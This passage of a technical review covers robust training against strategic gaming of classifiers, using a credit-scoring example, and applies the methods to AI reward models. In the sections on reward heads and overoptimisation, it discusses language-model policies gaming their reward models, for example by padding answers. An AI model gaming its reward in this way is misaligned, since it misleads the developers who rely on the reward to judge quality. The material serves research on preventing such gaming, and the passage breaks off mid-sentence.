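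Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld fix this by adding a penalty of $\lambda\,k(\theta)$, which they call dual norm regularisation. Let $q(y{=}1)=\tau$ be the share of repayers. Adding the penalty to the repayers' part of the loss gives

$$\tau\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max\Big\{\tfrac{\lambda}{\tau}k(\theta),\;\;1-s+\big(\tfrac{\lambda}{\tau}-1\big)k(\theta)\Big\}\,\Big|\,y=1\Big].$$

When $\lambda\ge\tau$, the reach no longer has a negative coefficient, so the loss is the maximum of two convex functions and is therefore convex. For the single repayer, $\tau=1$, and a penalty with $\lambda=1$ makes the loss $\max\{|\theta|,1\}$, which is convex. With $\lambda=½$, the loss is 1 at a weight of zero and ½ at weights of −1 and 1, so the bump remains. The required $\lambda$ does not depend on prices, so the same value works for every cost in the set.

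Machine learning engineers more commonly penalise the Euclidean length of the weights, which is known as $\ell_2$ regularisation. This can also make the loss convex, but only with a much larger coefficient. The main text and the appendix of the paper give different bounds. The one that the appendix proves is

$$\lambda\;\ge\;\tau\,\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\|_2 = \frac{\tau}{\sigma_{\min}},$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the lowest price. Suppose half of applicants repay, and changing one feature costs 1 per unit and changing another costs 0.01. With dual norm regularisation, $\lambda=½$ is enough. A weight of 1 on the expensive feature alone adds 0.5 to the loss, and a weight of 1 on the cheap feature alone adds 50. With $\ell_2$ regularisation, $\lambda$ has to be at least 50, and a weight of 1 adds 50 on either feature. The bank would hardly be able to use the feature that applicants find difficult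 to change. With a set of costs, the coefficient would have to suit the lowest price anywhere in the set.

### What the penalty gives up

The same algebra has a consequence that Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld do not state. If the weights stay fixed and the reach grows by a small amount $\Delta$, each repayer's loss can fall by at most $\Delta$. The average loss can therefore fall by at most $\tau\Delta$, while the penalty grows by $\lambda\Delta$. If $\lambda\ge\tau$, the penalised loss never falls as the reach grows, so the worst cost is always the one with every price at its lower limit. Training against the whole set then gives the same result as training against this one cost with the penalty.

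In the four-applicant example, half of the applicants repay, so $\lambda=½$ adds twice the reach to the total loss. The worst totals become 5.5 for a bias of 0 and 4.0 for both −1 and −2, so the penalised objective ranks the two stricter biases equally, although only one of them classifies the repayer at 0.5 correctly.

This weakens the paper's case that planning for a set is better than deliberately overestimating gaming. Unlike overestimating alone, the penalty moves weight away from easily gamed features, which shortens the interval of possible reaches and so limits how far an estimate can be off. But when $\lambda\ge\tau$, the upper price limits, which protected good borrowers from a threshold set too high, no longer affect training.

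The bank could regain that protection by learning the weights with the penalty and then choosing the bias without it. Once the weights are fixed, the interval of reaches is fixed too, and the worst loss without the penalty is convex in the bias. In the example, this gives a bias of −1.

### Two ways to train

Because the loss is convex in the weights for every cost, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld can use Danskin's theorem, a standard result about functions defined as a maximum. The theorem implies that the largest loss over all costs is convex in the weights too. It also gives a direction for updating the weights, because the slope of the loss under the worst cost is a valid slope for the maximum. If several costs tie for worst, any of their slopes will work.

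The first algorithm, a subgradient method, therefore runs MaxLossCost on the current weights in each round, computes the slope of the penalised loss under the cost it found, and takes a step downhill. It takes smaller steps for the weights of features that are easy to manipulate, since a small change in such a weight has a large effect on the reach. After $T$ rounds, it returns the weights that had the lowest worst-case loss.

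Each round of the first algorithm uses all the data. With large datasets, engineers prefer to compute each step from a small random batch, but the worst cost for a batch may not be the worst for the population. The second algorithm therefore uses a finite list of candidate costs prepared in advance. Because only the reach matters, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld vary all the prices together, from the highest values to the lowest, and space the candidates evenly in $1/\sigma_i^2$. Ten values then give ten candidates, whereas varying 100 prices separately would give $10^{100}$ combinations.

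The algorithm, called stochastic mirror descent-ascent, assigns a probability to each candidate cost. In each round, it computes the loss of every candidate on the batch, multiplies the candidate's probability by the exponential of a constant times that loss, and rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Candidates under which the classifier does badly therefore gain probability. The algorithm then takes a gradient descent step on the classifier's weights to reduce the average loss under these probabilities. After the last round, it returns the average of the weights over all rounds.

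If $\lambda$ is large enough to guarantee convexity, much of this procedure is unnecessary. The lowest cost is then also the worst for the population, so the bank could run ordinary stochastic gradient descent on that cost alone. The list of candidates would be useful for a loss whose maximum can lie inside the interval.

### What the guarantees cover

Three theorems support the method. Theorem 2.5 connects the loss on the training data to errors on new applicants. Let $X$ be an upper bound on the length of the feature vectors, and let $B$ be an upper bound on both the Euclidean length and the dual norm of the weights, for every cost in $C$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier and every cost in the set satisfy

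$$\text{error rate under } c \;\le\; \text{average training loss under } c \;+\; \frac{B(4X+u_*)+3\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt n}.$$

The bound holds for all the costs at once, so the bank can apply it to the worst one without knowing the true cost. It also corrects the bound of Levanon and Rosenfeld, whose proof left out the part that comes from the reach. For example, with $B=1$, $X=3$, $u_*=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the last term is about 18 percentage points with 10,000 applicants and 1.8 with a million. Very cheap features make it larger, since a weight of 1 on a feature with a price of 0.01 requires $B$ to be 100.

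The theorem does not depend on how the bank trained its score, so a bank that already has a linear score could run MaxLossCost on it without the penalty, add the last term, and get a limit on the error rate for any cost in the set.

Theorem 5.2 concerns the subgradient method. With high probability, the classifier $\hat\theta$ that it returns after $T$ rounds satisfies

$$\max_{c\in C}\,\text{error}^{\,c}(\hat\theta)\;\le\;\min_\theta\max_{c\in C} R^{c}(\theta)\;+\;O\!\left(\frac{LB}{\sqrt T}+\frac{(X+u_*)\big(B+\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}\big)}{\sqrt n}\right),$$

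where $R^c$ is the expected strategic hinge loss including the penalty, and $L$ limits how steep the loss can be. Four times as many rounds halve the error from stopping early. The number of features does not appear directly when the cost uses a $p$-norm with $p\le2$, which includes Euclidean length.

For the stochastic method, Theorem 5.3 limits the expected worst-case loss in a similar way. The excess over the best possible value is of the order of

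$$\frac{LB}{\sqrt T}+B(X+u_*)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(TD)}{T}},$$

where $D$ is the width of the widest interval of $1/\sigma_i^2$. Working from batches therefore adds only a logarithmic factor, and widening the set has little effect on this rate, although it lengthens the list of candidates and makes each round slower.

Both theorems give guarantees relative to the best achievable worst-case loss, which may itself be high. No threshold works for both costs on the two-plane population from the previous section, and the method cannot change that. The guarantees also assume that applicants respond rationally and that the true cost is in the set.

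Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's work is entirely theoretical. Alhanouti and colleagues have since used the same loss and the same family of costs in simulated college admissions, taking some inputs from real data on admissions and costs. A simulated college that expected its rule to change future costs gave up some accuracy in the first round but had a lower total loss over both rounds. Part of the gain came from new costs that made gaming harder. But the simulated applicants responded exactly as the model assumes, so the results are not evidence of how real applicants would behave.

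### Moving the method to a reward model

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld write about people who are accepted or rejected. Applying their method to the developer's assistant means extrapolating from the algebra, and some parts of the method carry over better than others.

Suppose the developer freezes a language model and uses its internal representation of a prompt and an answer, a list of numbers $\psi(x,y)$, as fixed features. The reward model is then a linear layer on these features, $r(x,y)=\theta^\top\psi(x,y)$, often called a reward head. The lemma about the reach still holds because this reward is linear in the features. If a policy can shift $\psi$ by at most $u_*$ in a norm scaled by $\Sigma$, it can raise the score by at most $u_*\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\theta\|_*$. Dual norm regularisation would reduce the weight on directions that a policy can shift easily, such as one that tracks the length of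 an answer. If the developer labels single answers as acceptable or unacceptable and uses the score to block the unacceptable ones, the loss and both algorithms apply unchanged.

Reward models for assistants usually learn from comparisons, though, and the Bradley-Terry loss does not change if gaming raises both scores by the same amount. A cautious developer could assume that only the rejected answer gains from gaming, which gives a loss of

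$$\log\big(1+\exp(-[\,r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\,]+k(\theta))\big).$$

Here the reach has a plus sign in every comparison, so the loss is convex without any penalty. But the theorems about accept-or-reject errors do not cover this loss. Even with a guarantee on comparisons, we could conclude little about the trained policy, because an applicant stops at the threshold, whereas a policy continues to gain from a higher score.

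A norm also probably doesn't describe what a policy can do. The KL penalty depends on how probable an answer was under the reference policy, and two answers with nearly the same probability can have very different features. Some shifts in $\psi$ may correspond to no text, and changing a single word may cause a large shift. Developers also normally train the whole network along with the reward head. This changes the features during training, so a penalty they estimated for one version of $\psi$ may be wrong for the next.

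### Scores that are not linear

A bank that scores applicants with a neural network has a related problem, because the score is no longer linear in the features applicants change. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld (2025) studied this case in *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers*. Under a linear score with a Euclidean cost, everyone who changes their features moves in the same direction, so gaming has the same effect as shifting the threshold. With a curved boundary, people move in different directions, and gaming changes the shape of the boundary.

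Suppose nobody will move farther than a distance $\alpha$, and the bank accepts everyone within a circle of radius $r$. Everyone within $r+\alpha$ of its centre can then get in. The boundary has become flatter, with its curvature falling from $\kappa=1/r$ to

$$\kappa_\Delta=\frac{\kappa}{1+\alpha\kappa}.$$

If the bank accepts people inside a circle, the group that gets in will fill a circle with a radius of at least $\alpha$, however small the bank makes its own. If the bank instead rejects people inside a circle, the rejected circle shrinks, and it disappears if its radius is less than $\alpha$. Neural networks can normally approximate almost any boundary, but Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld prove that this is no longer true once people respond.

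This can limit accuracy even when the bank knows the cost exactly. Suppose one repayer is at 0 on a line, two defaulters are at −0.5 and 0.5, and everyone can move by up to 1. Every point the repayer can reach is also within reach of at least one defaulter, so the bank can't accept the repayer without accepting a defaulter too. It can do no better than reject all three. If nobody could move, a non-linear score would classify them perfectly. In experiments on synthetic data, Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld found that the highest possible accuracy fell as the classes overlapped more and people could move farther. With heavily overlapping classes, it was still well above what linear scores could achieve, so non-linear scores remain worth using.

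Before the bank can train such a score against gaming, it has to work out how people would respond, and there is usually no formula for that. Perdomo and colleagues replaced the accept-or-reject decision with the score itself and assumed that applicants maximise the score minus the cost of changing their features, a problem a computer can solve by gradient ascent. But real applicants gain nothing from a score above the threshold. Geary, Gao and Gouk (2025), in *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers*, showed that the approximation predicts that some people will move farther than necessary and that others will stay where they are even though acceptance would be worth the cost.

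Their alternative is to look for the cheapest change that leads to acceptance. With $h$ for the score, acceptance worth 2 and a small margin $\gamma$, the problem is

$$\min_z\; c(x,z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(z)\ge\gamma,\;\; c(x,z)<2.$$

They turn each constraint into a term with its own multiplier:

$$\mathcal L = c(x,z)-\mu_1\,(h(z)-\gamma)+\mu_2\,(c(x,z)-2),\qquad \mu_1,\mu_2\ge0.$$

The computer lowers this expression by changing $z$ and raises it by changing the multipliers. As long as the bank would still reject $z$, $\mu_1$ grows and pushes $z$ towards acceptance. At the end, the computer checks whether the bank would accept the new features and whether they cost less than 2. If either condition fails, the applicant keeps the original features.

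The search may stop at a local optimum. A concave score with a convex cost would rule this out. Geary and colleagues write that a convex score with a convex cost would also do so, but that is not correct in general. For example, if $h(z)=z^2-1$ and an applicant starts at 0.1, moving to 1 and moving to −1 are both local optima, but only moving to 1 has the lowest cost. The method can therefore miss some gaming, but because of the final check, every case it finds is one that a rational applicant could carry out.

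They tested it on Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset for predicting which people will soon be in financial distress. A small neural network trained without regard to gaming classified 73.6% of people correctly when nobody responded and 50.0% when people responded as their method predicts. After they trained the network against those responses, its accuracy was 62.5% and 54.3%. The training thus lowered accuracy on honest data by about 11 points and raised it under gaming by about 4. The test used the same response method as the training.

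Geary, Gao and Gouk (2026) improved the training in *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical*. Changing a weight affects the loss by changing both the score of the features people submit and which features they submit. Earlier methods regularly recomputed people's responses, but ignored how the responses would change when choosing each step. The new method uses the implicit function theorem to include this change. The solution to the applicant's problem satisfies a set of equations, and differentiating them shows how the solution moves when a weight changes.

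This training gave the highest accuracy under gaming on six of nine datasets and tied for the highest on one. On three of the six, the lead was small enough for the confidence intervals to overlap. On a dataset of mobile phone records, it reached 64.5%, while a version that ignored the second effect reached 86.0%. Geary and colleagues describe the gains as consistent, which overstates these results. They tested only linear models and networks with two hidden layers, which are far smaller than the language models used to build reward models.

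Both methods also assume that the cost of gaming is known. To train a neural network against a set of costs, the bank would have to repeat the search for every applicant under many candidate costs, because a single reach no longer summarises them. Since the search can miss ways of gaming, the worst loss it finds may not be the worst possible.

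## How should the set of possible responses be chosen?

The guarantees of robust training hold only if the true response is in the set. A larger set makes that more likely, but it also makes the bank prepare for responses that will never happen, which usually lowers accuracy. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld assume that the designer already has a lower and an upper limit for each price. A bank that has never used a score before has to estimate those limits or describe its uncertainty in another way.

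### Paying people to game a score

Researchers can measure how hard gaming is by paying people to do it. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) describes an experiment that did this with 1,557 people in Kenya. The researchers built an app that recorded how participants used their phones, much like the apps that lenders use to turn phone records into credit scores. Each week, the app gave every participant a randomly chosen challenge. In some weeks it paid for a single behaviour, such as 3 Kenyan shillings for each text sent in the evening, up to 1,000 shillings (about 10 dollars). In control weeks it paid nothing for changing behaviour. Because the offers were random, the researchers could attribute differences in behaviour to the payments.

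Their response model assumes that changing a behaviour by $\Delta$ costs $\tfrac12 c\Delta^2$, so someone who earns $b$ per unit of change will change it by $b/c$. The 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, a later version of the paper, estimates $c$ at about 0.035 cents for texts sent and 0.48 cents for calls made. A payment of 3 cents per text or call would therefore produce about 86 extra texts or 6 extra calls a week.

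The cost estimates for all the behaviours span more than twelve orders of magnitude. The highest, for time spent near the research centre, shows only that people hardly reacted to the offer. This imprecision matters little because errors in high costs barely change the reach.

Björkegren and colleagues then trained a linear rule on the behaviour that they expected after people responded. With $x_i$ for a person's natural behaviour, $C_i$ for their cost matrix, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for the intercept and weights, the rule minimises

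$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(y_i-\alpha-\beta^\top(x_i+C_i^{-1}\beta)\big)^2\Big].$$

This shrank the income-prediction rule's weight on outgoing texts from −0.50 to −0.10 shillings per text. The weight on outgoing calls, which are harder to change, fell only from 0.66 to 0.53.

In the last phase, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to participants it judged to be, for example, high earners. The researchers randomly varied whether it used a standard rule or the robust one, and whether participants saw the formula. According to the 2025 version of *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, showing people the formula worsened the standard rules' performance by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points) and the robust rules' performance by 9.3% (standard error 4.2 points). This is good evidence that a measured response model can help with real people. However, participants had only a week for each challenge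 and fairly little to gain. Borrowers who face the same score for years could share tricks or write software that sends texts for them, which would make gaming the score easier.

Asking people what they would do is cheaper than paying them to do it, but it worked less well. Answers to hypothetical questions implied a cost of changing texts about a hundred times higher than the one in the experiment, and made texts and calls look almost equally hard to change. Björkegren and colleagues used their response model to predict that, once people knew the formula, rules built on these answers would give about four fifths of the benefit for income that rules built on the measured costs gave, but none of the benefit for intelligence.

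The researchers also checked whether they needed several weeks of data from each person. When they kept one random week per person, the average cost estimates had a correlation of 0.9987 with those from the full data. A bank could therefore run a similar trial with people who each apply only once.

The Kenyan rules treat the estimated costs as correct and minimise the average error. To protect against mistakes in the estimates, a bank could turn their margins of error into ranges of possible costs and train against those. It would still be assuming that the trial captured the kinds of gaming people will use later.

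### People who respond imperfectly

How people respond doesn't depend only on how hard each change is, because they may misjudge the rule or ignore it. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, criticise the usual assumption that everyone knows the classifier and responds perfectly. Under that assumption, an applicant either moves exactly to the threshold or stays put. Scores after deployment should therefore pile up at the threshold and leave a gap just below it.

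Real data often look different. Many American lenders used a cutoff of 620 points on the FICO credit score for their best rates, but a dataset from 2003 shows no jump there. Yelp rounds restaurant ratings to the nearest half star, and the ratings show no significant jumps at the rounding points either. New York's high school exit exams did show jumps at the pass marks, because teachers adjusted grades to lift students just over them. The jumps disappeared after the state reformed grading in 2012. Exact gaming thus seems to require the precise control over scores that teachers had and students lacked. A policy in training is more like the teachers, because its developer adjusts it using the reward model itself.

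Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a noisy-response model in which each person responds perfectly to a slightly wrong version of the classifier. If the classifier has weights $\theta$, the person responds to $\theta+\xi$, where $\xi$ is random noise with mean zero. Someone who thinks the threshold is lower than it is will stop short of the real threshold and waste the effort.

Even tiny mistakes by applicants about where the threshold is can change which threshold is best. In the earlier example, good borrowers have scores around 2 and bad borrowers have scores around −2, both with variance 1. If the reach is 1 and everyone responds perfectly, a threshold of 1 misclassifies 2.3% of applicants. If everyone is slightly unsure where the threshold is, about half of those who try to reach it fall short. The error at a threshold of 1 then rises to 5.1%, mostly because the bank rejects good borrowers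 it had expected to move up. A threshold of 0.5 would lower the error to 3.7%. Jagadeesan and colleagues also find that noisy responses lead to less strict thresholds than perfect responses do, and to a lower burden on people who deserve acceptance.

Their paper also suggests a broader set. They require that nobody spends more on changing features than acceptance is worth. This expenditure constraint limits how far people can move without assuming that they move at all. A bank could treat every response within this limit as possible. In the worst case, all the bad borrowers within reach of the threshold would be accepted, and all the good borrowers below it would be rejected. With a reach of at most 1, the worst-case error is 9.1% at a threshold of 1 and 6.7% at a threshold of 0.5. The interval cost sets of Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld don't include such cases, because everyone in them has the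 same reach and uses it perfectly.

### A ball around the expected response

A designer who doubts a response model but doesn't know which part of it is wrong can allow for any departure from it up to a certain size. *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction* (Xue and Sun, 2024) starts from a nominal distribution map $D(\theta)$, the designer's best guess at the data that a model with parameters $\theta$ will bring about. The ball around each $D(\theta)$ contains every distribution $Q$ with $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,D(\theta))\le\rho$. A model's robust risk is its highest expected loss over the distributions in its ball. The designer picks the model with the lowest robust risk, which the paper calls the distributionally robust performative optimum.

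Searching through all the distributions in a ball sounds impossible, but a standard duality result reduces it to a search over one number:

$$\max_{Q:\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|D(\theta))\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;=\;\inf_{\mu>0}\Big\{\mu\log\mathbb{E}_{D(\theta)}\big[e^{\ell/\mu}\big]+\mu\rho\Big\}.$$

The worst distribution multiplies the probability of each outcome by $e^{\ell/\mu}$ and rescales, so outcomes with high losses become more common. The algorithm alternates between searching for the model with the lowest average of $e^{\ell/\mu}$ under the nominal map, with $\mu$ fixed, and updating $\mu$. The search can use any existing method for performative prediction. A designer can also choose $\mu$ directly instead of setting a radius.

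Suppose the bank's response model predicts an error rate of 5%, and the bank sets $\rho=0.1$. The minimum is at $\mu\approx0.72$, where each error gets about four times the weight of a correct decision. After rescaling, the worst-case error is about 17.3%. To check this, the divergence between error rates of 17.3% and 5% is

$$0.173\log\frac{0.173}{0.05}+0.827\log\frac{0.827}{0.95}\approx0.1.$$

By definition, if the ball contains the true response to the chosen model, the true error cannot exceed 17.3%. Xue and Sun also bound how much worse the robust choice can be than the best possible model. For small $\rho$, their bound is about $\sqrt{\rho V}$, where $V$ is the variance of the best model's loss under the nominal map. Their proof replaces the best model's true risk with its nominal risk and drops a factor of $\sqrt2$ that appears in their toy example. The corrected argument gives about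 $2\sqrt{2\rho V}$ and also requires the ball to contain the true response to the best model.

### How large should the ball be?

A divergence of 0.1 means little to a loan officer, so the bank needs a way to choose the radius. Xue and Sun suggest listing some plausible distribution maps and finding the smallest radius that covers them. The designer has to try several radii, because the chosen model depends on the radius and the divergences depend on the model. But a designer who can list the plausible maps could train against the list itself, without adding all the other distributions in the ball.

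Their other method is to pick the radius that works best on a small calibration sample from the true distribution. This isn't possible in one-shot deployment, because no such sample of responses exists beforehand. The method suits other kinds of uncertainty, such as poor performance on a minority. In one simulation, Xue and Sun used 125 people with known group membership to choose how strongly to emphasise high losses. This narrowed the gap between the majority and the minority but somewhat reduced average performance.

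We can sometimes choose the radius from prior knowledge. If a group makes up at least a fifth of the population, its distribution lies within $-\log 0.2\approx1.61$ of the overall one. Xue and Sun warn that such a radius could be too cautious. For example, if the overall error rate is 5%, the group's error rate can be at most 25%, even if every error falls within the group, but the ball includes distributions with error rates as high as 73%.

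They tested the approach on the credit data that Perdomo and colleagues had used, with three features that applicants could change and six that they couldn't. The nominal map set the strength of gaming at 0.5, while the true strength ranged from 0 to 1. As the radius grew, performance became more even across this range. The robust models improved worst-case performance most when the range was wide, but too large a radius made them worse than the ordinary optimum. A radius of 0.04 produced fewer classification errors than the ordinary optimum at every strength, including 0.5, where the response model was exactly right. Part of the gain must therefore have come from something other than protection against a wrong response model, probably because both methods minimised a smooth loss instead of the number of errors.

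In a second experiment, the designer knew how two features responded and assumed that the other seven did not respond. The ordinary optimum had lower risk when that assumption was right, but the robust version had a better worst case when the assumption was moderately or badly wrong.

### When a ball changes nothing

With a constant radius, the worst-case error depends only on the nominal error. For $\rho=0.1$, nominal errors of 2%, 5% and 10% become worst-case errors of 10.9%, 17.3% and 25.7%. The worst-case error rises with the nominal error until the worst case reaches 100%, so the classifier with the lowest nominal error also has the lowest worst-case error. The bank therefore deploys the same classifier with a more pessimistic forecast of its error.

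*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016) establishes this kind of equivalence for $f$-divergences, a family that includes KL divergence, in ordinary classification, where the ball surrounds a fixed training distribution. The argument carries over to a distribution map because every $D(\theta)$ gets a ball of the same radius. The paper also shows a similar result for the smoother losses that engineers use in training. If the designer may choose any function as the score, robust training puts each applicant on the same side of the threshold as ordinary training does, though it can change how far the score is from the threshold.

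Real designers choose from a limited family, such as linear scores. With a smooth loss, robust training can then select different weights than ordinary training does, as it did in Xue and Sun's experiments. These weights may not make fewer errors, because robust training over the ball limits the worst-case smooth loss rather than the number of errors.

Differences in the size of losses can also change which score is chosen. Suppose accepting a defaulter costs the bank 5 and rejecting a good borrower costs 1. One score accepts defaulters in 1% of cases and makes no other mistakes, so its average loss is 0.05. Another rejects good borrowers in 6% of cases, for an average loss of 0.06. The first is better if the response model is right. With $\rho=0.1$, however, the worst-case losses in the ball are 0.40 for the first and 0.19 for the second, so the second is better by that measure.

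For gaming, the most useful change is to let the radius depend on the score. A score that relies on easily changed features leaves more room for surprises than one that relies on age, so it should get a larger ball. For example, a score with a nominal error of 7% and a radius of 0.02 has a worst-case error of 12.6%, which beats the 17.3% of the score above. Xue and Sun already have a formula that could supply such radii. In their credit experiment, they estimate the divergence between the true and the nominal response as

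$$\tfrac12\,(\varepsilon_{\text{true}}-0.5)^2\,\theta^\top A^\top\Sigma^{-1}A\,\theta,$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{true}}$ is the true strength of gaming, $A$ picks out the features that applicants can change, and $\Sigma$ is here the covariance of the data. It grows with the square of the weights on gameable features. Xue and Sun use it only to set one radius for all models.

### What a KL ball leaves out

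A distribution in a KL ball can make any outcome more or less common, but cannot add one to which the nominal map gives probability zero. This is a problem when the nominal map assumes perfect responses, as in strategic classification. If the bank expects a reach of 1 and sets its threshold at 1, its nominal map gives probability zero to final scores between 0 and 1, because everyone who started there moves up. If the true reach is only 0.5, some people will remain in that gap. The divergence is then infinite, so no finite radius is large enough to include the true distribution. The same problem arises if people misjudge the threshold and stop short of it.

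Stronger gaming fits in the ball more easily. If the true reach is 2, more people end up at the threshold, where the nominal map already puts some. In the example with two bell curves, a radius of about 0.168 is enough to include this response. The true error would be 8.0%, but the worst case in the ball is 15.2%, because the ball also contains distributions that applicants could not produce, such as some in which good borrowers become bad ones.

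Xue and Sun's credit experiment has no such gap. The applicants all shift by the same amount instead of stopping at a threshold, so the data stay smooth.

### Measuring how far people move

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average move needed to turn one into the other, where $c(z,z')$ measures the size of a move from $z$ to $z'$. Two groups of applicants whose scores differ by a hundredth of a point are therefore close, even if no two scores are equal. A Wasserstein ball can include outcomes that the designer has never seen, as long as they lie near ones that occur.

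Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026), in *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, apply this distance to performative prediction. Instead of fixing a radius, they subtract a penalty $\lambda$ for each unit of distance, which gives

$$\sup_Q\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]-\lambda W_c(Q,D(\theta))\big\}=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\Big[\sup_{z'}\big\{\ell(z';\theta)-\lambda c(z,z')\big\}\Big].$$

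A smaller $\lambda$ allows larger departures. The right-hand side looks like an applicant's best response, except that an imaginary opponent chooses each move to increase the bank's loss. The opponent usually moves a defaulter towards acceptance, which the defaulter also wants, but it moves a good borrower towards rejection, which no applicant would choose.

For a linear score and the hinge loss, a simple bound connects this approach to the dual norm. Suppose labels stay fixed and moving an applicant costs $\|\Sigma^{1/2}(x'-x)\|$, with $\Sigma$ once more the cost matrix. A move of unit cost changes the score by at most $\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\theta\|_*$, and the hinge loss changes by no more than the score does. If the average move costs at most $\rho$, the average loss can rise by at most

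$$\rho\,\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\theta\|_*.$$

This is how far an applicant with a budget of $\rho$ can move, so guarding against a Wasserstein ball has much the same effect as dual norm regularisation.

But the bank has to supply $\Sigma$. To measure how close two applicants are, it must decide how many years of age count as much as one extra credit line, which brings back the problem of the unknown prices. Choosing a distance is harder for the assistant. Counting changed words puts an answer close to one that adds "not" and reverses its meaning, while the distance between internal representations depends on the network that produces them. A KL ball doesn't require choosing a distance, because it only compares probabilities.

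Wang and colleagues let $\lambda$ depend on the deployed model, so their framework allows larger balls for gameable scores, which a constant radius rules out. However, their algorithms retrain on new data after each deployment until the model is optimal for the data it causes, rather than computing the best single deployment. The algorithms also require the opponent's problem to be concave, which for many losses means a large $\lambda$ and therefore a small ball.

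### Sets that change with the score

Because a score can change the prices of gaming, Alhanouti and colleagues let the range of possible prices depend on the weights. In their model, a vector $\omega$ sets the new costs, and its possible values satisfy

$$F\omega\le h+G\beta,$$

where $\beta$ contains the weights of the first rule and the designer chooses $F$, $h$ and $G$ from experience or past data. In the simulated college admissions, the two features are SAT scores and extracurricular activities, and the price of changing feature $i$ is proportional to $1/\omega_i$. With weights of 0.85 on the SAT and 0.15 on activities, the inequalities let the price of raising an SAT score fall to 47% of its original value. With the weights swapped, it can fall to 60%.

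Alhanouti and colleagues simulated a college that makes a decision in each of two rounds, with 100 applicants per round. They compared a college that accounted for the effect on costs with one that ignored it.

| Per 100 applicants | Considers the effect | Ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes, round 1 | 26.8 | 25.9 |
| Mistakes, round 2 | 7.4 | 23.7 |
| Qualified applicants who gamed, round 1 | 23.5 | 9.1 |
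| Unqualified applicants who gamed, round 1 | 13.4 | 24.6 |
| All who gamed, round 2 | 2.5 | 18.3 |

Over both rounds, the number of mistakes fell from 49.7 to 34.2. Qualified applicants bore part of the burden, because more than twice as many of them changed their features in the first round. The college could change its rule between rounds, but a designer with only one deployment would have to train a single set of weights against the worst costs in both periods.

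The result also depends on correctly specifying whether more weight on a feature makes gaming it cheaper or more expensive. In the simulation, gaming a feature can become cheaper as its weight increases. The price of test preparation followed the opposite pattern when colleges made tests optional. Both directions are plausible in general, since demand can raise prices but can also attract new suppliers. A designer who is unsure should include both in the set.

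Simplifying the problem to solve it quickly adds further error. Alhanouti and colleagues' simplified method took about 12 seconds instead of almost five hours, but its solutions were on average 24.5% worse than the best one. The gap ranged from 8% to 44%, depending on the bounds they assumed for two auxiliary variables.

### Robustness to different prompts and annotators

Developers can also use DRO when they fit a reward model to comparisons, and the formulas look much the same. With $P$ for the distribution of the training comparisons, they minimise

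$$\max_{Q:\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim Q}\big[-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

This can help if medical questions are more common among users than in the training prompts, or if the annotators underrepresent some group of users. It does not model gaming, because the centre $P$ stays the same whatever reward model the developer trains. Xue and Sun make the same distinction between their method and ordinary DRO, which ignores how the model affects the data.

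Enlarging the ball doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 1% of the answers in the training data are heavily padded, and a policy trained on a flawed reward model pads 97% of its answers. The divergence between these two rates alone is about 4.3. In a ball of that size, any reward model that misranks more than about 1.3% of the training comparisons has a worst-case error of 100%, so this measure can't distinguish good reward models from bad ones. A developer who wants protection against padding has to model how training will change the policy and centre the set on the predicted responses.

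### Coverage and caution

The same threshold can look safe or dangerous depending on the set. The table gives the worst-case error for the two bell curves and a threshold of 1. Both balls surround the response with a reach of 1 and are just large enough to include the response with a reach of 2.

| Responses that the bank treats as possible | Worst-case error |
|---|---|
| Everyone has a reach of 1 | 2.3% |
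| Everyone has the same reach, between 1 and 2 | 8.0% |
| Reaches differ, up to 2, and some people may not respond | 15.9% |
| KL ball, radius 0.168 | 15.2% |
| Wasserstein ball with fixed labels, radius 0.124 | 29.1% |

The KL ball gives almost the same guarantee as the set in which people may have any reach up to 2, but it covers less of what applicants might do because it leaves out every response in which someone stays in the gap below the threshold. The Wasserstein ball includes these responses, but it also lets the opponent push more than half of the good borrowers below the threshold. Much of the protection from either ball is against things that applicants would not or could not do. The balls make more sense when the designer doubts the data themselves, for example because the records contain errors.

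A set built from limits on individual behaviour wastes less, but it can also become too wide. If the bank allows for any reach up to 1, with no guarantee that anyone responds, the best threshold has a worst-case error of 6.7%. This rises to 15.9% for a maximum reach of 2 and 30.9% for a maximum of 3. At 4, every threshold has a worst-case error of 50%. If the bank could show that everyone has the same reach, even without knowing what it is, a threshold of 2 would reduce that to 25%.

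## Can a reward model protect itself by scoring cautiously?

The developer can roughly predict what kinds of answers the policy will learn to give, but not how good those answers will be. One remedy is pessimism, which lowers an answer's score when the reward model is uncertain about it. The policy then gains less from unfamiliar answers. This stops gaming only if the reward model is uncertain about the answers it overrates.

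### The true reward rises and then falls

Asking people to judge a policy's answers throughout training would be expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model instead. It picked the better answer in each pair, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell, which researchers call overoptimisation. Larger proxies and more training comparisons reduced this effect but did not remove it.

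For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold reward over the reference policy followed the curve

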